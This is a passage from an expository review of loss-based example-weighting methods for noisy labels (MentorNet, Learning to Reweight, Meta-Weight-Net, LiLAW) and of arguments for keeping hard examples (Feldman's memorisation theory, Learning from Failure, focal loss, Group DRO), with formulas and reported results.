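- the difference between that loss and a moving average of a chosen percentile of recent losses
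- the recorded label
- the percentage of training completed, as a whole number from 0 to 99

The second input is the difference between the loss and the percentile's moving average. If that average is 2.5 early in training, a loss of 2 is 0.5 below it. If the average later falls to 0.5, the same loss is 1.5 above it.

The losses and differences go into an LSTM, a network that processes sequences. It can take values from the last few passes through the data, which lets the mentor use variation in the student's predictions, as Active Bias does. But in the CIFAR experiments, Jiang and colleagues used only the current pass. The label and the training percentage each go through an embedding layer, which turns each possible value into a list of learned numbers. Two more layers combine everything into one weight between 0 and 1. The design doesn't seem critical, since a plain two-layer network could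 reproduce existing rules reasonably well.

For the first 20% of training, the mentor keeps or drops each example at random, regardless of its loss. Jiang and colleagues found that this burn-in period stabilized the student's predictions and helped it learn simple, common patterns first.

After the burn-in, each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a mini-batch, which is a small random set of training examples.
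2. Compute the mentor's inputs for these examples with the current student.
3. Have the mentor compute their weights.
4. Move the student's parameters in the direction that lowers the weighted loss.

The usual self-paced algorithm trains the student to convergence, recalculates every weight and repeats. This wastes computation early in training, when the weights are still poor, and storing a weight for every example makes it harder to train on several machines. MentorNet computes weights only for the current mini-batch. The mentor stays fixed most of the time, and in the experiments Jiang and colleagues updated it twice, after changes to the student's learning rate.

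### A copied rule and a trained detector

MentorNet has two forms, which differ in what the mentor learns. In the first, MentorNet PD (for "predefined"), the mentor learns to imitate a rule that people have already written down. It needs no clean labels. The rule comes from choosing the weight $v$ between 0 and 1 that minimises

$$v\ell + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_2 v^2 - (\lambda_1 + \lambda_2)v$$

where $\ell$ is the example's loss and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are settings. The derivative is zero at

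$$v = 1 - \frac{\ell - \lambda_1}{\lambda_2}$$

and the rule replaces any result above 1 with 1 and any result below 0 with 0.

With $\lambda_1 = 1$ and $\lambda_2 = 2$, a loss of 0.5 gives 1.25, which is clipped to a weight of 1. A loss of 2 gives a weight of 0.5, and a loss of 3.5 gives −0.25, which is clipped to 0. An example has full weight when its predicted probability $p$ is above 0.37 and no weight when $p$ is below 0.05. As $\lambda_2$ shrinks to zero, the slope becomes the sharp cut-off of self-paced learning.

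The second form, MentorNet DD (for "data-driven"), has no preset rule. Jiang and colleagues took 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images whose true labels they knew and trained the mentor to predict whether each recorded label was correct (1) or wrong (0), so its output estimates the probability that a label is correct. The training loop uses this estimate as the example's weight. They also used the same mentor to weight examples from CIFAR-100, which has different classes, without needing any true labels from CIFAR-100.

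They added uniform noise, drawing each replacement label from all the classes, including the correct one. These are the accuracies on clean validation images for a ResNet-101 student, a large image network with 84 million parameters:

| Data and noise | Unweighted | Self-paced | MentorNet PD | MentorNet DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
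| CIFAR-10, 80% | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-100, 80% | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.35 |

MentorNet DD did best in every row, and its lead was widest under heavy noise. MentorNet PD was usually within a few points of self-paced learning, but on CIFAR-10 at 40% noise it was eight points worse. So putting a rule inside a network gained little by itself. The largest gains came from MentorNet DD, the only method in the table that had true labels to learn from.

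The CIFAR-100 results are stronger evidence because MentorNet DD had no true labels from that dataset, so what it learned on CIFAR-10 must have carried over. But the noise was uniform in both datasets, so the mentor could have learned how uniformly wrong labels behave on CIFAR-10 and applied that to CIFAR-100. Uniform noise also leaves a strong signal. Even at 80% noise on CIFAR-100, at least 20% of the images in each class keep their correct label, while each wrong label appears on only about 0.8% of them. These tests don't show whether a mentor trained on one kind of noise would work on another.

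The gains were much smaller with a second student, a version of the Inception network with 1.7 million parameters. On CIFAR-10 at 40% noise, MentorNet DD raised its accuracy from 0.73 to 0.76, and on CIFAR-100 at 80% noise from 0.15 to 0.20. On CIFAR-10 at 20% noise, self-paced learning did slightly better than MentorNet DD, with 0.80 to 0.79. MentorNet DD probably helped less here because the small student couldn't memorise many wrong labels. Even with clean labels, it fitted only 83% of its CIFAR-10 training images, while ResNet-101 fitted all of them.

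Jiang and colleagues also tested MentorNet on WebVision, a collection of 2.4 million web images with real labelling errors. On a subset with 50 classes, accuracy was 63.8%, compared with 58.5% for unweighted training and 57.6% for self-paced learning. With the entire collection, MentorNet scored 70.8% on WebVision's validation images, compared with 66.6% for a network with tuned dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. These results are better evidence for practical use than the CIFAR results because the labelling errors were not artificially introduced. But they are averages over all images, so they don't show how accurate the student was on atypical ones.

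### What MentorNet's theory covers

Jiang and colleagues prove that if the loss is smooth enough and the steps shrink at a suitable rate, the gradient of the weighted objective with respect to the student's parameters goes to zero. The student therefore approaches a stationary point, where small changes to its parameters no longer affect the objective to first order. This point may not be a local minimum, let alone the global one. The proof also doesn't show that the weights are good, since training would converge even if the mentor gave every example a weight of zero.

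A second result, on robustness, is that if the mentor takes only the loss as input and gives less weight as the loss rises, the student minimises a flattened loss of the kind Meng and colleagues derived for self-paced learning. Jiang and colleagues note that this doesn't hold for every mentor, though the ones they plotted mostly gave less weight to higher losses. The mentor from pass 21 gave high-loss examples more weight than the one from pass 76, which supports the argument that the best rule changes during training.

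A mentor that meets this condition also takes weight away from correctly labelled hard examples, such as the horse standing in the sea.

### Learning to Reweight

MentorNet DD learns which labels are correct, but a correct label isn't always useful, and the researcher's real aim is a student that does well on new data. Ren and colleagues therefore define the best weights as those that, after training, give the student the lowest loss on a trusted set. Finding them exactly would mean training a student to the end for every possible choice of weights. Learning to Reweight approximates this at each training step:

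1. Draw a mini-batch of training examples and a mini-batch from the trusted set.
2. Write a trial update of the student as a function of the training examples' weights, starting with every weight at zero.
3. Calculate how the trusted loss after the trial update would change if each weight rose slightly.
4. Give a positive weight to every example that would lower the trusted loss and zero to the rest, then rescale the weights to add up to 1.
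5. Discard the trial update and make the real one with these weights.

The third step has a simple form. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of training example $i$ and $g_v$ the average gradient on the trusted examples. Raising the weight $\varepsilon_i$ moves the parameters by $-\alpha g_i$ per unit of weight, where $\alpha$ is the step size, so the trusted loss changes at the rate

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{trusted}}}{\partial \varepsilon_i} = -\alpha\, g_v \cdot g_i$$

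The weight is therefore proportional to $g_v \cdot g_i$ when that product is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose a model has two parameters and the trusted gradient is (2, 1). Three training examples have gradients (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 0.5). Their dot products with the trusted gradient are 3, 1 and −1.5, so their weights, scaled to sum to 1, are 0.75, 0.25 and 0.

This can separate examples that have the same loss. In the farm dataset, a real donkey pulls the student in the same direction as the trusted donkeys. A horse labelled "donkey" looks like the trusted horses but pulls the opposite way, so it gets no weight. Ren and colleagues show that, in each layer of the network, the product depends on the similarity of both the inputs and the gradients. The weight of an atypical example therefore depends on what is in the trusted set. If no trusted photograph resembles a horse in the sea,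 training on that horse may do little to reduce the trusted loss, in which case its weight will be close to zero.

The method takes about three times as long as ordinary training. Ren and colleagues prove that the loss on the trusted set never goes up if the steps are small enough and each one uses the whole set, but this guarantee doesn't extend to new examples.

Their experiments include random weights, a control that researchers often leave out. At each step, the program drew each example's weight from a normal distribution and replaced negative weights with zero, so about half the examples had no influence on that step. The table compares random weights with learned weights at 40% noise. In the last two columns, the noise relabels images from every class as a single "background" class. Figures are test accuracies in percent.

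| Training | CIFAR-10, uniform | CIFAR-100, uniform | CIFAR-10, background | CIFAR-100, background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.0 | 50.7 | 59.5 | 37.8 |
| Ordinary, then fine-tuned on trusted set | 78.7 | 54.5 | 82.8 | 54.2 |
| Random weights | 86.1 | 58.0 | 69.5 | 36.6 |
| Learned weights | 86.9 | 61.3 | 86.7 | 59.3 |

On CIFAR-10 with uniform noise, random weights improved accuracy over ordinary training by 18 points, compared with 19 for learned weights. On CIFAR-100, random weights achieved more than two-thirds of the gain from learned weights. Ren and colleagues suggest that random weights act as a strong regulariser, making it harder for the network to memorise individual labels. Gains under uniform noise are therefore weak evidence that a method has identified which labels are wrong. MentorNet's controlled tests all used uniform noise, and none of the baselines used random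 weights throughout training.

Background noise is a better test because random weights helped much less there. Learned weights beat them by 17 points on CIFAR-10 and 23 on CIFAR-100. But the simpler method of stopping ordinary training early and then fine-tuning on the trusted images scored 85.2% on CIFAR-10, 1.5 points below learned weights.

Learning to Reweight needs very few trusted examples. With 40% of CIFAR-10 labels changed to one class, cutting the trusted set to 15 images lowered accuracy by only about two percentage points, and using more than 100 images did not improve it overall. The trusted set can be this small because it only has to indicate which update directions help, while the student learns the details from the much larger training set.

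### Meta-Weight-Net

Learning to Reweight calculates new weights at every step and keeps no rule from one step to the next. In *Meta-Weight-Net*, Shu, Xie and colleagues (2019) found that these weights fluctuated a lot during training. Their method instead learns a curve, using a tiny mentor network that takes only an example's loss as input and outputs a weight between 0 and 1. The mentor has one hidden layer of 100 units and 301 parameters in total, which is enough to approximate almost any continuous curve, including those of self-paced learning and focal loss.

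Each training step first computes a trial update of the student as a function of the mentor's parameters. It then adjusts the mentor so that the trial update would give a lower loss on a mini-batch from the trusted set. Finally, it discards the trial update and trains the student with weights from the adjusted mentor.

The mentor's adjustment uses the same gradient agreement as Learning to Reweight, but the examples affect a shared curve that maps loss to weight. An example raises the curve at its own loss if its gradient agrees with that of the trusted set, and lowers it if the gradients disagree. Suppose 100 training images have losses close to 3. Seventy are mislabelled, with an agreement of −1 each, and thirty are correct but atypical, with an agreement of +1 each. The total is −40, so the curve falls at that loss and all 100 images lose weight, including the thirty correct ones.

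The curves that Shu and colleagues obtained are probably the best evidence for learning the rule:

- With 40% uniform noise, the weight fell as the loss rose, as in self-paced learning.
- With correct labels but classes of very unequal size, the weight rose with the loss, as in focal loss.
- On Clothing1M, a million shopping photographs with labels taken from sellers' text, the weight rose at low losses and fell at high ones.

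Meta-Weight-Net therefore learned opposite weighting rules for different problems, and a mixed rule for real data, where moderately hard examples seem to be useful and very hard ones are often mislabelled. Its accuracy on Clothing1M was 73.7%, compared with 68.9% for ordinary training, though it also had 7,000 clean images to guide it. The best of the other methods scored 73.5%.

Shu and colleagues also compared several weighting methods on CIFAR with and without noise, using 1,000 trusted images. These are average test accuracies over five runs, in percent:

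| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, 40% uniform | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, 40% uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 95.6 | 68.1 | 80.0 | 51.1 |
| Self-paced | 90.8 | 86.4 | 59.8 | 46.3 |
| MentorNet | 94.4 | 87.3 | 73.3 | 61.4 |
| Learning to Reweight | 92.4 | 86.9 | 73.0 | 60.8 |
| Meta-Weight-Net | 94.5 | 89.3 | 78.8 | 67.7 |

The clean columns show how much accuracy each method loses when no labels are wrong. On CIFAR-100, self-paced learning lost 20 points, MentorNet and Learning to Reweight lost about 7, and Meta-Weight-Net lost about 1. This supports the case for learned weights, since Meta-Weight-Net kept its loss small without any input indicating that the labels were clean. Ren and colleagues attribute Learning to Reweight's small drops in accuracy on clean data to the trusted set, which is a small sample with its own biases.

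The results in the noisy CIFAR-10 column are less impressive when compared with random weighting. Ren and colleagues' random weights scored 86.1% with the same type of student and noise rate, and self-paced learning and MentorNet beat that by about a point or less.

Weighting also isn't always the best use of a trusted set. When Shu and colleagues tested class-dependent noise on CIFAR-100 at a 40% error rate, Meta-Weight-Net scored 58.6% and GLC scored 62.2%. GLC uses the trusted set to estimate how often each class gets each wrong label, then corrects the loss accordingly. This lets it learn something from mislabelled images instead of only reducing the harm they do, as weighting does.

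A single weighting curve is limited because the same loss may mean different things in different classes. For example, high losses may usually come from labeling errors in the horse class but from rare breeds in the donkey class. *CMW-Net* (2022) extends Meta-Weight-Net with weighting curves that depend on the class. Two images from the same class with the same loss are still hard to tell apart.

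### When the trusted set stops helping

Both methods depend on the trusted set's gradient, which shrinks as the student learns. Once the student gives every trusted label a probability near 1, that gradient is close to zero, leaving little to compare the training examples' gradients with.

In *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels*, Zhang, Holtz and colleagues (2025) analysed a version of Learning to Reweight that keeps a weight between 0 and 1 for each example and adjusts it gradually. In their model, training has three phases. First, the weights of correctly labelled examples rise to 1 and those of mislabelled examples fall to 0. The weights then stay there while the student learns the trusted set. Finally, when the trusted loss is close to zero, approximation errors outweigh the remaining signal, and the mislabelled examples' weights are no longer guaranteed to stay at zero. In an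 experiment with two classes of handwritten digits, these weights did drift slightly upwards late in training.

The second phase avoids an objection to weighting in general. Zhai and colleagues proved that weights can make no difference to the final model, but their proof assumes positive weights, so it does not apply while weights are exactly zero. This suggests ending training, or freezing the weights, before the student has fitted the trusted set perfectly.

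The theorem needs strong assumptions. It covers very wide networks with two classes, and it assumes that gradients are positively related for any two examples from the same class and negatively related for any two from different classes. This excludes hard examples, such as a correctly labelled horse that the network represents as more similar to the trusted donkeys than to the trusted horses. The formula pushes the weight of such an example towards zero, as it would for a mislabelled one.

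Zhang and colleagues also propose a method that needs less computation because it has no trial update. It compares the student's internal features for each training example with those of the trusted examples, and raises the example's weight if the most similar trusted examples share its label. With 2,000 trusted images, it reached 73.2% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with 40% class-dependent noise, compared with 61.7% for the best competing method they tested. On CIFAR-10 with 50% uniform noise, it matched the leading methods at 87.0%. They report that Meta-Weight-Net overfitted markedly to noisy labels in their comparison, a less favourable result than Shu and colleagues' own.

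### LiLAW's three learned numbers

Moturu, Muzammil and colleagues (2025), in *LiLAW*, reduced the mentor to three numbers, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\delta$. The weight depends on $p$ and on $p_{\max}$, the highest probability the student gives to any label:

$$v = \sigma(\alpha p - p_{\max}) + \sigma(p_{\max} - \beta p) + e^{-(\delta p - p_{\max})^2/2}$$

Here $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The first term is meant to be large for easy examples, the second for hard ones and the third for those in between. When $p$ is low, $p_{\max}$ shows whether the student gives no label a high probability or gives a high probability to a different label.

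After each ordinary training step, the program freezes the student and draws a mini-batch of validation examples, whose labels may themselves be noisy. It then adjusts the three numbers to lower the weighted validation loss. The method needs no trial update, so it adds little computation. In one test, a pass through the data took 3 minutes 19 seconds instead of 3 minutes 1 second.

This objective takes less compute, but it also changes what the method learns. Because the student is frozen, the only way to lower the weighted loss is to lower the weights. Moturu and colleagues show that $\alpha$ therefore always falls and $\beta$ always rises, until they reach limits that keep the three numbers in order. The validation data affect only how fast $\alpha$ and $\beta$ change. Learning to Reweight and Meta-Weight-Net, by contrast, change a weight only if doing so would improve the student on the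 trusted set.

LiLAW doesn't always give more weight to easy examples. At its default starting values ($\alpha = 10$, $\beta = 2$, $\delta = 6$), a label that the student confidently accepts, with $p = p_{\max} = 0.95$, gets a weight of 1.28, while one it confidently rejects, with $p = 0.05$ and $p_{\max} = 0.95$, gets 1.90. Moturu and colleagues give an example with other values that reverses the order, with 2.14 for the accepted label and 1.82 for the rejected one. They describe the continued emphasis on confident disagreements as intentional, so LiLAW's results can't count as support for down-weighting hard examples.

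Its theory assumes that a correct label is more common than any single wrong one. Under that assumption, if two examples have the same recorded label but only one is labeled correctly, the formula's first term is larger for the correctly labeled example and the second term is smaller. The theorem doesn't cover the weight itself, which is the sum of the terms.

LiLAW's measured gains are mostly modest. Moturu and colleagues took a pretrained image network and retrained only its last two layers on CIFAR-100. With 50% uniform label noise, LiLAW raised accuracy from 75.2% to 76.6%, and with clean labels it made almost no difference. On ten medical image datasets, most changes were under five points, although accuracy on one set of tissue images rose from 31.8% to 52.2% at 50% noise. On Clothing1M, LiLAW reached 71.4%, about two points below Meta-Weight-Net, which had the advantage of clean images.

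### Learned weights for language-model data

The trial updates in Learning to Reweight and Meta-Weight-Net require a great deal of computation for large language models. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) describes using such methods directly on data at pretraining scale as computationally prohibitive. Pretraining research has therefore moved towards assigning one weight to each source or subject area, but even these weights can be unstable when learned directly at full scale.

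Some recent experiments learn only two weights, one for each group of training examples. *Select-then-differentiate* (2026) trains GPT-2, a small language model, on two sources and sets their weights by the loss on held-out text. When one source was noisy, every weighting method tested did better than equal weights. *Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization* (2026) applies the same idea to fine-tuning a model with about a billion parameters, with one weight for responses that people preferred and another for responses they rejected. These weights can reduce the influence of a bad source, but every example in a group gets the same weight, including rare, correct ones.

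Other work still weights individual examples. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) extends the Meta-Weight-Net approach to training on people's preferences between responses, without requiring a trusted set of clean data. The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) lists resistance to noisy and poisoned data among the benefits of weighting. It also warns that badly calibrated weights can make training unstable or emphasise a narrow signal at the expense of general performance.

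BOOST, from *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), weights synthetic trajectories (machine-generated records of multi-turn interactions), some of which are biased or have little connection to real interactions. A small added network computes a weight for each trajectory and is trained so that the language model does well on real validation data. Because this network takes the trajectory itself as input, it can give different weights to two examples with the same loss, which Meta-Weight-Net cannot do.

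## The case for keeping hard examples

A weighting rule based on loss is likely to drop atypical examples, which may be a model's only way to learn the cases they represent. Vitaly Feldman made this argument mathematically. Researchers trying to stop models from relying on spurious cues reached a similar view through experiments.

### The long-tail argument

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations. Pictures of birds, for instance, include many species, photographed close up, in foliage or against the sky. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, so even a large dataset contains some of them only once. Feldman calls such an example a singleton. If the rest of the data doesn't reveal a singleton's label, the model can only get it right by memorising it.

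Whether this is worth doing depends on how common the subpopulation is, which can't be judged from a single example. Suppose, adapting one of Feldman's examples, that half of all farm photographs come from 500 recurring settings, such as horses on beaches, each accounting for one photograph in 1,000. The other half come from 500,000 oddities, each accounting for one photograph in a million. A training set of 1,000 photographs will contain about 184 of the recurring settings exactly once, along with about 500 oddities.

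The learner therefore has 684 singletons and can't distinguish the oddities from the recurring settings. Memorising the oddities gains almost nothing, because they will hardly ever come up again. But a learner that memorises no singletons has to guess on the 184 recurring settings, which make up 18.4% of future photographs.

The general result uses the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once. If $\alpha$ is a subpopulation's frequency and $n$ is the number of training examples, this is

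$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha^2 (1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha (1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}$$

The factor $\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$ is proportional to the chance of seeing the subpopulation exactly once, so the fraction is an average of $\alpha$ weighted by that chance. A model that gets a singleton wrong also gets the rest of its subpopulation wrong, which costs $\tau_1$ in accuracy on average. Feldman proves that

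$$\text{error} \;\ge\; \text{lowest possible error} + \tau_1 \times \text{expected number of unfitted singletons}$$

Here the lowest possible error is that of the best learner with the same data.

Feldman works this out for a Zipf distribution, where the $i$-th most common subpopulation has frequency proportional to $1/i$. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training examples, $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$ and about 17% of the examples are singletons. With ten classes, a learner that guesses on these 8,500 examples gets about 7,650 of them wrong, which adds about 7 percentage points to its error. Even the best learner has an error of about 15%, because it has never seen some subpopulations. With two classes, guessing is right half the time, so the added error is about 4 points.

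These figures depend on many subpopulations having a frequency near $1/n$. Feldman also proves that the added error almost disappears without such subpopulations, because the common subpopulations then appear many times and nearly all the singletons are outliers.

In this model, the best learner can also memorise an atypical example without changing its other predictions. Real networks may not be able to do this. In the experiments by Arpit and colleagues, accuracy on new data fell as the network fitted random labels.

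The theorem applies to examples that the model fails to fit, so it counts only against down-weighting methods that leave hard examples unfitted. Those methods also protect best against wrong labels.

### Wrong labels in the tail

Feldman extends the result to noisy data. A learner should still fit a singleton if its recorded label is more likely to be right than any other label, given everything else in the dataset. Not fitting it then increases the learner's expected error by $\tau_1$ times the difference between the probability of the recorded label and that of the next most likely one.

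Suppose an animal is labelled "donkey", but the rest of the data suggests a 95% chance that it is a horse and a 5% chance that it is a donkey. With 18% uniform label noise over ten classes, a donkey is labelled "donkey" 82% of the time and a horse is labelled "donkey" 2% of the time. The relative weights are therefore 0.05 × 0.82 = 0.041 for a correctly labelled donkey and 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019 for a mislabelled horse. The label has a 68% chance of being right, so the learner should fit it. If annotators instead confuse horses and donkeys with each other 18% of the time, the weight for a mislabelled horse rises to 0.171. The label then has only a 19% chance of being right, so the learner should not fit it.

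Feldman believes the condition usually holds on standard benchmarks, where noise is low and falls mainly on atypical examples. It is less safe to assume for labels collected cheaply from the web. The theory also supports down-weighting when a wrong label falls on a common type of example, because similar examples reveal the correct label. It conflicts with the case for down-weighting on rare examples, for which the rest of the data gives little guidance. In *SoK*, a review of research on memorisation, Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023) say that mislabelled examples and useful examples of rare subpopulations are statistically indistinguishable during training.

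Arpit and colleagues found that some regularisation methods made random labels harder to fit without much effect on test accuracy. Feldman argues that this doesn't contradict the theory, because nearly all of those networks still fitted the true labels almost perfectly, so they were still memorising. Only two methods left a noticeable share of the true labels unfitted, and with those, test accuracy fell along with the ability to fit random labels.

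Feldman also points to differentially private training, which limits the effect of any single example on the model and so prevents it from memorising individual labels. In 2017 results from Papernot and colleagues, private training lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers. Private training also adds random noise, so the lack of memorisation may not explain the whole drop.

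### Removing memorised examples

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on real images. Their memorisation score for an example is the probability that a network classifies it correctly after training on it, minus the probability when the example is left out. Retraining a network for each omitted example would take far too long, so they trained thousands of networks on random 70% subsets of the data. For each example, they compared the networks trained on it with those that weren't.

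On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, about 32% of training examples had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number of random examples lowered it by about 2.6. The gap is small, but the memorised examples helped accuracy more than random ones even though they included mislabelled images and outliers, which probably contributed little or nothing.

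Feldman and Zhang then looked for pairs in which a memorised training image raised accuracy on a particular test image by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,015 such pairs in CIFAR-100, involving 888 test images, and 774 of these test images depended on a single training image. Removing the training images in these pairs, at most 2% of the data, had the following effect on average accuracy over 100 runs:

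| CIFAR-100 test images | All training images | Influential images removed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 76.06% | 73.52% |
| The 888 affected images | 72.14% | 45.38% |

Nearly all of the overall loss came from the 888 affected images. This fits the theory well, since each memorised image mainly helped with images very similar to it.

However, near-duplicates account for some of the effect. Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-copies or pictures from the same set of photographs, and a model in use may rarely be given a near-copy of its training data. More than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and those pairs looked very similar but mostly came from different sets. The original tests used only images, though Usynin and colleagues report that later work found the same pattern in text.

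*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports an experiment that suppressed memorisation without removing any data. It used ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet with very few training images in some classes. When a regulariser stopped the network from memorising, it failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images, though accuracy on better-represented classes sometimes improved. The experiment concerns rare classes rather than rare examples within a class, but it supports the prediction that limiting memorisation does the most harm where data is scarce.

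More data should reduce the need to memorise. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu, 2025) proves this for several simple two-class problems, in which an accurate model must store less information about its training data as the number of examples grows. However, *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised rare features can also help with new combinations of features. If so, a singleton may be worth more than Feldman's original model implies.

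Memorisation also has drawbacks that accuracy doesn't measure. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2021) describes problems in which any near-optimal model must store almost everything about many of its singletons, including details irrelevant to the task. This is a privacy risk if the singletons are, say, unusual medical records. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* adds that memorising atypical examples helps fairness but makes a model less resistant to small input changes designed to mislead it.

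### Examples that contradict a spurious cue

In Feldman's model, a hard example provides information about the subpopulation it comes from. When the data contains a spurious cue, a hard example can also reveal that the learner is using the wrong feature for all the other examples.

For *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues created the Waterbirds benchmark by placing photographs of waterbirds and landbirds on water or land backgrounds that usually matched the type of bird. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. They also used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with hair colour as the label and gender as the cue. Blond men are the smallest group, with 1,387 of 162,770 training images.

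About 1,050 Waterbirds training images show waterbirds on water. Suppose a model uses only the background and gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.95 over water and 0.05 over land. The table shows each group's total pull on the "waterbird" score under ordinary training and when each example is weighted by its predicted probability $p$.

| Group | Images | $p$ | Ordinary pull | Pull with weight $p$ |
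|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 1,050 | 0.95 | 52.5 | 49.9 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 0.05 | 53.2 | 2.7 |

In ordinary training, the 56 exceptions contribute about as much to the gradient as all the typical images together, so training favors a feature that works for both groups, such as the bird's shape. Weighting by $p$ cuts the exceptions' share of the gradient from a half to about 5%, which leaves little pressure on the model to stop using the background.

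Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) use this effect on purpose in *Learning from Failure*. They found that a cue does harm only when it is easier to learn than the real task. In one dataset, 99% of handwritten digits had the colour typical of their digit. A network trained to name the digit scored 50% on test images where colour and digit were unrelated, compared with 96% for a network trained without the cue. A network trained to name the colour was hardly affected by the digits.

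During training, the loss on images that matched a harmful cue fell quickly, while the loss on the exceptions rose at first and fell only later. Nam and colleagues compare this to Arpit and colleagues' finding that networks fit random labels late. The small-loss rule relies on the same pattern, but here the examples the network learns late have correct labels.

Learning from Failure trains two networks at once. The biased network uses generalised cross-entropy, which favours easy examples. The other network, which is meant to avoid the cue, uses ordinary cross-entropy with the example weight

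$$v = \frac{\ell_B}{\ell_B + \ell_D}$$

where $\ell_B$ is the biased network's loss on the example and $\ell_D$ is the other network's loss. Suppose the biased network gives a horse in the sea a probability of 0.05 and the other network gives it 0.5. The losses are 3.0 and 0.69, so the weight is 0.81. For a horse on grass, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.8, the weight is only 0.04.

Even when only 0.5% of training images contradicted the cue, the method raised accuracy on test sets where cue and label were unrelated. Accuracy rose from 35.3% to 63.4% on the coloured digits, and from 17.9% to 31.7% on CIFAR-10 images in which each class usually had its own kind of distortion. For hair colour in CelebA, accuracy on faces that contradicted the gender cue rose from 52.5% to 81.2%.

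An ablation gives more direct evidence about down-weighting. When 1% of the coloured digits contradicted the cue, the biased network performed close to random guessing on images that contradicted it, while a network trained with ordinary cross-entropy got about half of them right. Replacing the biased network with an ordinary one lowered the full method's accuracy from 74.0% to 49.9%, about the same as with no correction. Favouring easy examples therefore increased reliance on the cue, at least with clean labels and a cue that was right 99% of the time. The effect may be smaller when exceptions are more common.

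### Focal loss

Other methods give hard examples more weight without training a biased network first. *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (Lin, Goyal and colleagues, 2017) presents one for networks that find objects in photographs. This kind of detector checks around 100,000 possible locations in an image, nearly all of which contain only background. Each easy background location has a small loss, but their combined loss can overwhelm that of the few locations that contain objects.

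Focal loss gives each example the weight $(1-p)^\gamma$, and Lin and colleagues found that $\gamma = 2$ worked best. An example with $p = 0.9$ then has a weight of $0.1^2 = 0.01$, while one with $p = 0.1$ has a weight of $0.9^2 = 0.81$.

Suppose there is one object at $p = 0.1$ and 1,000 background locations at $p = 0.99$. With cross-entropy, the object has a loss of 2.3 and the background locations have a total loss of 10, so the background accounts for most of the loss. With focal loss, the object contributes 1.87 and the background locations together contribute 0.001.

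Lin and colleagues describe focal loss as the opposite of a robust loss. It made their simpler type of detector more accurate than the best existing detectors. However, their training procedure excludes some ambiguous locations before applying focal loss. These locations only partly overlap an object, so neither "object" nor "background" is clearly the right label. The procedure identifies them from the geometry of the image rather than from the loss.

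### Group DRO

Focal loss increases the relative weight of any hard example, whatever the reason for its difficulty. If researchers know which group each example belongs to, they can weight whole groups instead. Sagawa and colleagues' method, group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), trains the model to minimise the highest average loss of any group. At each training step, the algorithm raises a group's weight if its loss is high and multiplies each example's gradient by the weight of its group. A single mislabelled image in a large group barely affects the group's average loss, so the image gains almost no weight.

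Group DRO did not work well with the usual training settings, because the networks fitted every group almost perfectly and left the method little loss to redistribute. It needed stronger regularisation or early stopping. These are the worst-group test accuracies, in percent:

| Training | Waterbirds, ordinary | Waterbirds, Group DRO | CelebA, ordinary | CelebA, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
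| Strong penalty on large parameters | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 |

Stopping training early to avoid fitting wrong labels can reduce accuracy on rare groups. With ordinary training on Waterbirds, early stopping cut worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 6.7%, although average accuracy was still 93.8%. A network that can't fit every example fails to fit the rare group unless the training method gives that group more weight.

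Fitting a rare group's training examples isn't enough to make a model accurate on new ones. On the Waterbirds dataset, ordinary training with the usual settings fitted all 56 training images of waterbirds on land but still got 40% of new ones wrong. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) measured how strongly each training image affected the model's prediction for that same image. Group DRO reduced this effect somewhat for minority groups, and a method called MAT reduced it more. The paper concludes that memorisation was limiting accuracy on new images.

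This need not conflict with Feldman's theory, because Waterbirds has a feature that predicts the label in every group, the bird itself. A network that uses the background and memorises the exceptions hasn't learned that feature. Memorising is more useful when a rare example shares no such feature with the rest of the data.

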